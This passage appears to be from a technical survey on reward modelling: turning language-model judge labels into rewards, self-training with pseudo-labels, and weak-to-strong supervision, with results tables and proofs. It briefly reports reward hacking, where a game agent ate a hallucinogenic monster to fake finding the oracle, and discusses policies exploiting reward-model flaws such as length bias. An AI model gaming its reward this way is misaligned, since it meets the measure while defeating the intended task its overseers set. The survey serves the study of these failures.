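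The training software processed about 20,000 frames a second on one graphics card and 20 processor cores, which produced 2,000 to 4,000 messages a second. No 70-billion-parameter model could write an analysis of each message at that rate on comparable hardware. The agent that supplied the observations had trained for a billion steps, and a run of that length produces at least 100 million messages, 200 times the number of labelled pairs. Many messages repeat, so storing the judge's answers would save some calls, but those answers would still be comparisons between messages, and training the agent requires a numerical reward.

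An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The small network had evidently retained much of the judge's useful information, including that opening doors and finding stairs tend to lead somewhere useful. It also retained oddities, such as the judge's tendency to prefer longer messages. In a task that rewarded finding a character called the oracle, rewording the labelling prompt also changed the agent's strategy completely. With the original wording, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. With the reworded prompt, it went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The loophole was in the game's own reward, which Klissarov and colleagues had added to the learned one, but an agent trained on the game's reward alone hadn't found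 it.

Training a second model makes it slower to change what the agent is rewarded for. Klissarov and colleagues made one agent collect 106% more gold and another kill 150% more monsters by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt, but each new sentence meant relabelling the 500,000 pairs and training a new reward model. If the judge had supplied the reward directly, editing the prompt would have been enough.

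### Learning from other data

A reward model is most useful if it is accurate on the responses it will score. To train it for this, a developer can sample responses from the current policy, have the judge label them, and train the reward model on the labeled pairs. West-of-N does this with a pairwise teacher. But this is a stronger reason to replace an old reward model than to replace the judge, because a prompted judge doesn't need to be fitted to the policy's responses.

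A second model can also combine labels from several sources. The reward model in Constitutional AI was trained on human labels for helpfulness and model-written labels for harmlessness. It is less clear that mixing human and model labels helps when both cover the same quality. Lee and colleagues trained on both together and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. Liu and colleagues mention theoretical work from 2026 on when a large set of biased model labels and a small set of good human ones can together recover human preferences.

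The second model can be a judge that writes out its reasoning rather than a scoring network. *Nemotron 3 Nano* trains such a judge on two sets of human preferences and a synthetic safety set. Learning from several sources is therefore a reason to train a model, but that model may well be the judge itself.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose a judge labels thousands of pairs, each containing a correct answer and a confident wrong one, and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. A reward model that treats these pairs alike learns that the correct answer wins about 70% of the time, so it gives that answer the higher score nearly every time. The reward model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, provided the errors are independent and it doesn't memorise individual labels. If the judge always prefers the confident answer, averaging over many labels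 doesn't remove the error.

Results from Lee and colleagues are compatible with this. The extra-small PaLM 2 labelled summaries about 15 points less accurately than the large version. Human evaluators still preferred the policy trained using its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, beating the starting policy is a weak test, and it doesn't show that the reward model was more accurate than its labels.

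He, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that a model retrained on all of its own hard labels does not improve, so they keep only the confident ones. They take the claim from a textbook and don't test it.

A developer can also average judgements without a second model by running the judge several times on the same pair. Mahan and colleagues gained 1.6 points on one test set and 3.8 on another by taking a majority vote over 32 written judgements. Repeated sampling removes only the variation between the judge's runs on the same pair. A reward model can also smooth over mistakes that the judge makes consistently on one pair but not on similar ones, with no extra computation per score.

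### Scoring directly with the judge

Lee and colleagues tested what happens without the second stage. They prompted a language model to rate a single response from 1 to 10, read off the probability $P(i)$ of each rating, and computed the expected rating

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

which they rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the model gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the expected rating is 7.1, or about 0.36 after linear rescaling. The judge looks at one response, so there are no pairs to convert, and using probabilities gives a finer reward than ten whole numbers would.

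The judge was the extra-small PaLM 2. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy rewarded directly with the judge's scores to the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's pairwise labels. When they compared the two trained policies, they preferred the directly rewarded one 60% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. On helpfulness, the directly rewarded policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time, although the judge had the same weights as the starting policy.

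Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that distilling the judge's preferences into a reward model loses some of them. The other is that the reward model goes stale. Developers typically train it on responses from the initial policy, and the policy's responses become less like those as training changes it. Periodically retraining the reward model on fresh responses would help, but it takes time. The judge doesn't go stale in this sense because it was never fitted to that narrow set of responses.

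The experiment doesn't show how much either cause contributed. The reward model was trained on summaries from a dataset OpenAI published in 2020, so PaLM 2's summaries were new to it from the first step. A third possible cause is the extra-small model's strong position bias, which meant that many of its pairwise labels carried little information. Position bias can't affect a rating of a single response, so the model may be better at rating than at comparing. In that case, a reward model trained on its ratings might have done well too.

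The judge and the reward model were both extra-small, so cost was not a factor in this comparison. With a much larger judge, the developer would have to weigh a better reward against far more expensive calls.

### Judges trained to be rewards

Since 2024, much of the work on direct rewards has used generative reward models, which are language models that write a judgement ending in a verdict or a score. Many are pairwise, so they aren't reward models in the sense used here. Mahan and colleagues compared the options by training a Bradley–Terry reward model and a judge on the same UltraFeedback pairs, using Llama 3.1 8B. The judge wrote several analyses of each pair, and direct preference optimisation then made analyses that reached the labelled verdict more likely than those that didn't.

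On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model and the trained judge were both right about 74% of the time, against 68% for a judge that was only prompted. On RewardBench, a benchmark of other kinds of pairs, the trained judge reached 81.9% and the prompted one 77.8%. The difference was more dramatic after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic:

| Model | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, reasoning |
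|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Prompted judge | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Trained judge | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The reward model was the best of the three on familiar pairs but did worse than chance on unfamiliar ones. This supports the worry about staleness, although switching to a new benchmark is probably a bigger change than the policy's drift during training. The judges' figures also come from majority votes over 32 analyses, which would take a lot of compute to use as a reward.

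NVIDIA has since used such judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies its choice by citing earlier findings that they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so give the policy fewer errors to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge with 235 billion parameters that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each and ranks them. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt and combines the results into one reward per response, with adjustments that favour shorter answers. The number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of responses, but NVIDIA evidently decided that the judgements were worth the computation.

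Fewer papers compare the two kinds of reward directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scoring models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, while scoring models gained little even at 70 billion. *SHE* (2025) tried both kinds in the same reinforcement-learning pipeline for judging shopping-search results. Macro F1 rose from a baseline of 77.04 to 77.31 with a scoring model and 77.66 with a generative one. The difference between the two is too small to show much about which kind is better. *SHE* also notes that the scoring model gives no reasons that a developer could check when a score looks wrong.

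### Turning pairwise labels into a judge of single responses

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *CE-RM* that pairwise judging is one reason good benchmark results often fail to carry over to reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. A pairwise judge has to compare every pair in the group, and a rating method such as Elo then has to turn the verdicts into scores. They propose a 4-billion-parameter judge that evaluates one response at a time instead.

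The judge first reads only the prompt and writes a list of criteria for a good answer. It then scores each response against that list from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Using the same criteria for every response in the group makes their scores easier to compare. When Hu and colleagues tried this with a much larger prompted model, Qwen3-Max, shared criteria raised accuracy over plain scoring by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 3.1 points with four, and 3.2 points with six.

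Training such a judge would normally require people to score single responses, which is expensive. Hu and colleagues instead used about 5,700 pairwise labels. For each labelled pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria and evaluates both responses twice under each set. Suppose that under one set the preferred response scores 7.5 and 6, and the rejected response scores 6.5 and 5. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 7.5 gets a reward of 1 because it exceeds both of the rejected response's scores, and the one that gave 6 gets 0.5 because it exceeds only one. Each evaluation of the rejected response is rewarded in the same way for scoring below those of the preferred response. The judge thus learns to score single responses from pairwise labels, and it needs no comparisons when it is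 used.

The judge averaged 77.4% on five reward-model benchmarks. Averaging two evaluations of each response raised this to 79.2%, and averaging four raised it to 80.2%, partly because single scores, given in half points, often tie. Hu and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen3-8B and measured the results on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 66.5 on the original version of Arena-Hard and 14.4 on the creative-writing part of the second version.

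| Reward | Original, groups of 4 | Original, groups of 8 | Creative writing, groups of 4 | Creative writing, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger1, 32 billion parameters | 75.0 | 74.7 | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Hu and colleagues' judge without shared criteria | 71.0 | 72.1 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
| Hu and colleagues' judge | 75.7 | 77.6 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| The same, averaging four evaluations | 78.3 | – | 48.0 | – |

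The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the small judge scored about the same as one eight times its size on the original version with groups of four. Its lead in creative writing is much clearer. Hu and colleagues compared only generative judges in this experiment, with no Bradley–Terry reward model, so the results don't show that generative judges make better rewards than a scoring network.

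Their judge is itself a second-stage model. Qwen3-Max helped choose its training pairs and wrote the examples it first learned from. The judge gives each response a single number, but it takes more compute than a scoring network's forward pass because it has to write an analysis every time.

### When each choice wins

A scoring network is the better choice when training requires a very large number of rewards, when the judge is much bigger than the scoring network that could replace it, or when the developer plans many runs with the same preferences. The network needs training pairs that resemble what the policy will write, and preferably new pairs as the policy changes. At around 8 billion parameters, it may also be more accurate than a generative model of the same size.

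Using the judge directly makes more sense when it is small, when the policy is likely to move far from any existing preference data, or when the instructions are still changing. A judge that rates single responses is the natural choice here. Comparing all pairs is reasonable for small groups, since four responses make only six pairs, and it is most useful when the responses are too close for separate ratings to distinguish. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, which requires either a large budget or comparing each response with a few references instead.

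The evidence for direct judging is stronger on accuracy with unfamiliar responses than on the quality of the final policy. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is still the cleanest comparison of policies, but it used one small judge from 2023. A current version would also need a reward model that is trained on the policy's own responses, updated during the run, and given the same total compute as the judge.

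## Self-training: the first model labels new pairs for the second

Instead of prompting a model to judge pairs, a developer with some human labels can fit a first model to them. The developer then samples responses to new prompts, has the first model label the pairs, and trains the reward model on both sets of labels. This is called self-training, and it dates back to 1960s work on pattern recognition. It is cheap because nobody has to read the new pairs. But the first model learned from the human labels, so it isn't obvious what its pseudo-labels could add to them.

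Pace and colleagues tried the simplest version of self-training on OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data. They trained a first model on half of the human labels. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled two summaries from their own policy and had the first model pick the better one. A reward model trained on the human labels alone agreed with held-out human choices 70.9% of the time. Adding the first model's labels lowered agreement to 70.2% overall and, on pairs where the annotators were highly confident, from 78.0% to 76.6%. Pace and colleagues give no error bars, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain.

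The slope of the loss helps to explain this. If the reward model already predicts the probability given by a soft pseudo-label, the slope is zero and the label changes nothing. Hard pseudo-labels widen the existing gap between the two responses' rewards, so the model becomes more confident in the same preferences. The second model is a separate network and will prefer a different response from the first on some pairs, but the pseudo-labels don't favour differences that correct the first model's errors. Averaging over many labels can't remove the first model's consistent errors either.

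So the self-training methods that work either choose pairs the labelling model is likely to label correctly, or get better labels from it than it would normally give.

### West-of-N: the best and worst of 64

Pace and colleagues' own method, West-of-N, chooses the pairs. Its name combines "best of N" and "worst of N". On the summarisation data it works as follows:

1. Train a pairwise model on half of the human labels. This is the labelling model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5.
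2. For each new prompt, sample 64 summaries from the policy that reinforcement learning will later start from.
3. Run a knockout tournament. The labelling model compares 32 random pairs, then winners play winners and losers play losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain.
4. Keep those two summaries as a labelled pair and discard the other 62.
5. Train a reward model that scores single responses on equal numbers of human and West-of-N pairs.

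The tournament takes 64 samples and 94 comparisons per prompt, while plain self-training needs only one comparison per label. Comparing every pair of samples would take 2,016 comparisons.

| Training labels | Agreement with human choices | Agreement, confident annotators | Win rate of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus plain self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
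| Plus best against a random summary | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

For the last column, each reward model scored 64 summaries, and a separate rating model compared the highest-scoring one with a single ordinary sample. Pace and colleagues trained the rating model on human labels from the test set, so it is independent of the reward models' training data, though it would share any bias common to the annotators.

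On this dataset, the West-of-N reward model had the same accuracy as its pairwise labelling model, 72.5%. This is useful because reinforcement learning needs scores, and a scoring model trained on the same human labels was 1.6 points less accurate than the pairwise one. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N reward models matched or surpassed their labelling models across the summarisation data and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

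They also compared West-of-N with adding the other half of the human labels, and West-of-N helped as much or more. It raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, while earlier work had found a gain of about one point from doubling the human data. GPT-4 preferred summaries from a policy trained with West-of-N to those from a policy trained with all the human labels.

The two datasets differ in their responses as well as in the source of their labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether a pseudo-label is as good as a human label. The annotators had compared summaries that the policy would rarely write, while West-of-N used the policy's own summaries and picked pairs that were far apart in quality. Human labels on the policy's own summaries might have beaten both, but Pace and colleagues did not try this.

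Their ablations suggest that both the label quality and the choice of responses matter:

- Larger pools gave better reward models. At $N=2$ the method is plain self-training and does harm. As $N$ grew, GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels, eventually more than it did with the high-confidence human ones.
- A pairwise labelling model gave larger gains than a scoring one.
- Keeping only the West-of-N pairs with the highest predicted probabilities improved both accuracy and best-of-64 selection. Earlier work on the same data had found that filtering human labels by confidence was harmful. Pace and colleagues suspect that close calls are worth keeping when a person made them, because a person's verdict on a close call is better evidence than the labelling model's.
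- Dropping the pairs that the policy was least likely to write gave smaller gains in accuracy, but the reward model picked better summaries from the policy's own samples.

Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using each new reward model as the next labelling model. Agreement with held-out human choices fell, but best-of-64 selection improved significantly. The table shows the same pattern for pairing best with random. Held-out accuracy on responses from another source is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model ranks the responses it will score.

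Gains were smaller when the labelling model was weaker, as on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where it labelled only 66.9% of pairs correctly. The method is therefore less useful when there are too few labels to train a good labelling model.

### The guarantee and its premises

Pace and colleagues prove that West-of-N labels are nearly always correct if the labelling model is accurate enough. Let $P^*(y\succ y')$ be the true probability that $y$ is preferable to $y'$, and $P$ the labelling model's estimate. Assume that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair. Let $b$ and $w$ be the best and worst responses, meaning the pair with the highest estimate $P(b\succ w)$. As the pool grows without limit, no pair that the policy can write has a higher estimate. So for any pair $(y,y')$,

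$$P^*(b\succ w)\;\ge\;P(b\succ w)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P(y\succ y')-\varepsilon\;\ge\;P^*(y\succ y')-2\varepsilon.$$

The outer two steps use the error bound, and the middle one uses the fact that $b$ and $w$ have the highest estimate. If there is some pair on which the true preference is certain, so that $P^*(y\succ y')=1$, then

$$P^*(b\succ w)\ge 1-2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the label is correct with probability at least 0.9. The proof is sound, but its two premises are strong.

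The error bound has to hold on every pair. Suppose a labelling model is off by 0.02 on almost all pairs and by 0.6 on one pair in a million. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, and the theorem guarantees only a probability of at least −0.2, which is true of any probability. Held-out accuracy can't establish the bound because it measures average error, while the bound limits the worst error. Nobody knows how to measure the worst error of a neural network on arbitrary text.

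The other premise is that the policy sometimes writes a pair with a certain winner. Pace and colleagues assume this without argument when they set the highest true preference to 1. If the clearest available pair has a true preference of only $s$, the same argument gives $s-2\varepsilon$. If the policy answers a simple factual question the same way 64 times, no pair has a clear winner and the label is close to random. The confidence filter helps because a reasonably accurate labelling model would give all those pairs probabilities near one half, and the filter would drop the prompt.

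The filter does nothing for the first premise. A labelling model that badly overrates a response is confident about it.

### When a scoring flaw wins the tournament

An estimate consists of the true preference plus an error, and picking the highest of many estimates favours large errors as well as good responses. Suppose the labelling model has a flaw that 1% of responses trigger, such as a stock phrase that it wildly overrates, and that any response with the phrase wins its tournament. The probability that a pool of $N$ contains at least one such response is

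$$1-0.99^N.$$

If a flaw affects one response in a hundred, the chance that at least one response in the pool has it is about 2% for a pool of 2 and 47% for a pool of 64, and would be 92% for a pool of 256. With a pool of 64, the flaw therefore decides the winner for nearly half of the prompts.

How much harm this does depends on whether the phrase tends to appear in bad responses. If it does, up to 47% of the new labels could be wrong. If the phrase is unrelated to quality, almost all the labels stay correct, because an ordinary summary is still better than the worst of 64. The label would be wrong only when the summary with the phrase was itself the worst, which happens in about one in 64 such pools. Someone checking a sample of these labels would therefore find very few errors.

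The reward model would still learn the flaw. The phrase appears in the winning response in 47% of the new pairs and practically never in the losing one, so it predicts the label very well. The human-labelled half of the training data can't do much to correct this. If the phrase is equally rare there, only about 2% of human-labelled pairs have it in only one response, and that response wins about half the time. For every human-labelled pair that could teach the model to ignore the phrase, there are about 24 West-of-N pairs that favour it.

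Filtering by confidence could increase the share of flawed pairs. If the flawed pairs all rank near the top in confidence and the developer keeps the more confident half of all pairs, flawed pairs make up as much as 95% of the remaining pairs.

Pace and colleagues raise this danger. The same selection pressure causes over-optimisation when a policy trains against a reward model. They expected label quality to start falling at some value of $N$, but saw no decline up to 64. This is good evidence against a common flaw that favours bad summaries and that GPT-4 can detect. It is much weaker evidence against a flaw that looks harmless, because label accuracy would hardly change, or against a bias that GPT-4 shares. A more direct check would be to look for features that are far more common among tournament winners than among ordinary samples, and have people judge whether those features make a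 summary better.

### Keeping only the confident labels

In Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, He and colleagues label existing pairs and leave out those the labelling model is unsure about. They first train a language model on a small labelled set to read a prompt with two responses and output "A" or "B". They then apply it to a much larger unlabelled set. If the model gives either answer a probability of at least 0.8, the pair enters the training set with that answer as a hard pseudo-label. They then train a new model on the original labels and the pseudo-labels together, and repeat the process three times.

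Every round starts from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, so that no model makes more than one pass over the data. Every round also relabels the whole unlabelled set, so a pair can join the training data, leave it, or change its label as the labelling model changes.

The data came from eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 pairs in total. For Llama3-8B, He and colleagues used the labels of one-sixteenth of them and hid the rest. They tested on RewardBench:

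| Llama3-8B trained on | Training pairs | Share pseudo-labelled | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 52.0% |
| One-sixteenth of the labels | 43,750 | 0% | 68.8% |
| The same, after round 1 | 95,150 | 54% | 79.0% |
| After round 2 | 290,750 | 85% | 82.8% |
| After round 3 | 351,750 | 88% | 84.2% |
| All labels | 700,000 | 0% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap in score between a model trained on a sixteenth of the labels and one trained on all of them, whereas plain self-training failed on summaries. But a model trained on a quarter of the labels, with no pseudo-labels, scored 83.7%. The pseudo-labels therefore helped about as much as another 131,000 real ones, which is a substantial saving, though much less than the comparison with the full dataset suggests. Beyond a quarter of the labels, adding more of any kind improved the score little.

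The third-round model also trained on eight times as many pairs as the initial model, and each model made a single pass over its data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training on the task, which the initial model had only begun to learn, rather than from the value of the labels. He and colleagues don't report a control that would separate the two, such as a run without the threshold.

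There is still good reason to expect confident labels to help. Suppose the labelling model has learned that a correct sum is better than a wrong one, and is sure about pairs where the difference is obvious. In those pairs, the better response may also show its working or check its units. A model trained on many of them can learn to favour these habits too, and use them to judge pairs where neither sum is obviously wrong. Labels near one half would have added mostly noise. But the new model also learns any bias that goes along with the obvious cases.

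He et al. trained Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, with a quarter of the labels, and its average score rose from 52.4% to 62.5% over three rounds, compared with 65.8% using all the labels. On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with misleading pairs of chat responses, the untrained model scored 50.0%, which is chance. Its accuracy there fell to 36.0% after training on the quarter of labels and was 35.7% after three rounds of self-training. Over the same training, accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs rose from 52.5% to 94.4%. He et al. attribute the drop on Chat Hard to length, since the ordinary pairs favour longer answers and the hard ones favour simpler answers.

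Gemma-2B scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard even when trained with all the labels, so self-training didn't cause this problem. The larger Llama model's score fell to 40.8% after the initial training, but recovered to 59.2% with self-training and reached 65.4% with all the labels. He and colleagues think a larger model has enough capacity to learn both kinds of pair.

They also ran the loop with no new labels on PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model already trained by its developers to compare responses. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its accuracy on safety pairs rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. He and colleagues suggest that the new data filled a gap in PairRM's original training. That can't be the full explanation, because PairRM labeled the new pairs itself and was worse than chance on the benchmark's safety pairs. It may have been more reliable on the new pairs, but that is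 hard to know without the accuracy of its pseudo-labels.

A threshold of 0.8 is only meaningful if the model's probabilities are roughly right. He and colleagues found that Gemma-2B was underconfident before self-training and better calibrated afterwards, especially at high confidence. They acknowledge that a weak initial model can produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on, but expect the threshold to prevent most of this. The threshold does remove uncertain errors, but it leaves in the confident ones, which do the most damage in later rounds.

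The resulting model is pairwise, although the paper calls it a reward model, so a developer who wants scores for reinforcement learning still has to convert its comparisons or train a scoring model on its labels. He and colleagues used theirs to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, which needs no scores. A pretrained Gemma-2B aligned with labels from the self-trained model scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, against 1.76 with labels from the initial model and 1.41 with no alignment. All three scores are very low on a ten-point scale, but they show that the gain from self-training carried over to a policy.

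### Judges that learn from their own votes

Most of the newer work applies self-training to judges that write out their reasoning. A vote over several runs of such a judge is often more accurate than a single run, so training the judge on its own votes can bring a single run closer to the accuracy of the vote without any new information about preferences.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, found that voting alone doesn't give the full benefit. Their judge evaluates each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first response and +1 if it favours the second. They average the eight verdicts and add the average of the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum is the new pseudo-label, and a sum of zero gives no label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If three of the four earlier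 pseudo-labels favoured the second response, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the new pseudo-label favours the second response even though the latest vote favoured the first. Including the earlier rounds makes the labels change more slowly, so one unlucky vote early in training is less likely to push the judge's training in the wrong direction.

Reinforcement learning then rewards each run with 1 if its verdict matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. A run that matches also gets a bonus of 0.1 if its written critique is among the most similar to the other critiques of the same pair. The averages over five reward-model benchmarks were:

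| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preference labels | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on preference labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| The same, with earlier pseudo-labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| With earlier pseudo-labels and the critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The self-trained judge beat one trained by the same algorithm on real labels by 1.0 to 1.2 points. This is surprising, but a current language model has already learned a great deal about preferences before this training starts, so a few more labels may add little. One of the five benchmarks also directly rewards consistency, because it counts an answer as correct only if the judge gives it in both response orders, and Liang and colleagues report less position bias after training. But a consistent judge can still be wrong.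 If it wrongly prefers the longer answer in all eight runs, the pseudo-label will be very stable and the judge will get a full reward for repeating the mistake.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (*GRAM-R²*, 2025) combined several safeguards on a larger scale. They trained a separate model on about 40,500 examples to write a justification for any given preference label. This model wrote justifications for a million labelled pairs, which they used to train a judge. The judge then went through three rounds of self-training, each with half a million new unlabelled pairs. They took a majority vote over several runs, discarded labels below a confidence threshold, and removed examples whose justifications were malformed or far too long.

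The final judge, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, was 10.1 points more accurate on the benchmark RM-Bench than an ordinary scoring model and 6.9 points more accurate than an ordinary generative one. These gains include the effect of both the million labelled pairs and the written justifications, so they can't be attributed to the pseudo-labels alone. The separate model that writes the justifications will also produce an argument for whichever label it receives, even when the judge has chosen the wrong answer, and a check on format and length won't catch a persuasive argument for a wrong label.

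Agreement between two reward signals from one model can replace a vote. A policy trained with direct preference optimisation contains an implicit reward, and a developer can prompt the same policy to act as a judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the policy only on pairs where the two agree, and adds a loss that brings their probabilities closer together. But the two share all their weights, so they are likely to share many errors, and the added loss makes their agreement less informative as training continues.

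### Labelling a response that has no partner

All these methods label pairs. Single responses are even easier to find, because any log of a chat assistant contains one response to each prompt. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) turns them into training data by scoring each response and labeling it a winner if the score is above a threshold and a loser if it is below, with the same threshold for all prompts.

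This runs into the problem that preference labels don't fix the level of a prompt's scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The better and worse responses score 101 and 100 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, and the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both because the gap is 1 in each. But no single threshold sorts more than three of the four responses correctly. A threshold of 50, for example, calls both responses to the first prompt winners and both responses to the second losers. Ordinary held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem because it only compares responses within a pair.

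Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average of each labelled pair's scores towards zero:

$$L_{\text{centre}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r_c+r_r}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

If the penalty fully succeeded in the example, both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would sort them perfectly.

They also prove that the spread of these averages limits how much goes wrong between prompts. Write $m$ for a pair's average score, $d$ for its gap, and $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ for the Bradley–Terry loss. Compare the chosen response of one pair with the rejected response of another, independent pair, whose average and gap are $\tilde m$ and $\tilde d$. The score difference is

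$$\left(m+\frac{d}{2}\right)-\left(\tilde m-\frac{\tilde d}{2}\right)=\frac{d+\tilde d}{2}+(m-\tilde m).$$

Expand the loss around the first term. The part that is linear in $m-\tilde m$ averages to zero, because swapping the two pairs reverses its sign. The curvature of $\ell$ is at most ¼, so the remaining part is at most $\tfrac18\mathbb{E}(m-\tilde m)^2$, which equals $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(m)$. Since $\ell$ is convex, its average at $(d+\tilde d)/2$ is no more than the ordinary loss. Therefore

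$$L_{\text{between prompts}}\le L_{\text{within pairs}}+\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

In the example, the averages are 100.5 and 0.5, so the variance is 2,500 and the bound is useless. Once both averages are zero, the extra term vanishes.

Centring assumes that all pairs have the same average quality. If one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two terrible ones, the penalty pulls both pairs' scores to the same level. A high score then means that a response would probably win a typical comparison for its prompt, not that it is good in absolute terms. That is acceptable for training a model to rank responses within a prompt.

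Xu and colleagues developed the method for personalised reward models, which give different scores for different users and have only a few dozen labels from each. For each user, they fit a curve to the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The curve never decreases, and it converts a response's score into the probability that it is a chosen one. With a threshold of 0.8, they label a new response a winner for that user if its probability is above 0.8 and a loser if it is below 0.2, and leave out the rest. The same response can be a winner for one user and a loser for another. They then retrain the reward model from scratch on the labelled pairs and the pseudo-labelled single responses, and repeat the process.

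Their ablation shows how much the unknown offset matters. These are accuracies for users whose labels were part of the main training. The two HelpSteer2 columns use simulated users, with more sharply differing tastes in the second, and the Reddit columns use real annotators with 100 or 150 labels each:

| Training | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, sharper tastes | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
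|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Plus centring | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Plus pseudo-labels, no centring | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Plus both | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Without centring, adding the pseudo-labels lowered performance by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With centring, adding them raised performance by 0.5 to 1.8 points over centring alone. Centring by itself had almost no effect, as expected, because it penalises something that doesn't affect comparisons within a pair. For new users, whose few labels were introduced only after the main training, the gain was smaller, from 0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four differences was clearly above zero.

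The confidence threshold mattered much less than centring. On HelpSteer2 with sharper tastes, Xu and colleagues varied it from 0.5, which keeps nearly every response, to 0.9, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. This is a counterexample to He and colleagues' view that a threshold is essential, though the setting is different. Xu and colleagues trained only a small scoring layer on top of Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with frozen weights, and such a small layer has little capacity to memorise bad labels.

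Xu and colleagues' method had a higher average accuracy than seven other methods on all four benchmarks they used. Its lead over the next best method was largest on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' votes between chatbots, where it scored 82.0% against 79.8%. With only 38 users in that benchmark, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. None of the seven methods uses unlabelled responses, and Xu and colleagues left out methods that do because those methods aren't personalised.

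They also tested self-training on unlabelled responses from unfamiliar models, after reversing 20% of the preference labels to make the task harder. When the unlabelled responses came from the same six language models as the labelled ones, self-training gained 3.2 points over training on the labelled pairs alone. The gain shrank steadily as they replaced these responses with ones from two other models, falling to 0.7 points when all the unlabelled responses came from those two.

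## A small labelling model that trains a larger reward model

Self-training usually involves two models of about the same size, but a developer can also fit a small model to the human labels and use it to label the training data for a much larger reward model. A large language model has already learned a lot about facts, arithmetic and tone from pretraining, and it may need the labels only to learn which of these to judge. It could then become more accurate than the small model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. It could also just learn to predict the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.

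### OpenAI's experiments in 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, weren't trying to save money on labels. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used small models as stand-ins for those people. Their design has three steps:

1. Fit a small pretrained model to gold labels and have it label new examples. This is the labelling model.
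2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered compares the three accuracies:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{labelling}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{labelling}}}.$$

If the labelling model is right 60% of the time, the student 64% and the ceiling model 70%, the student has recovered 40% of the 10-point gap between the labelling model and the ceiling model. A student that is only as accurate as its labelling model recovers 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling recovers 100%.

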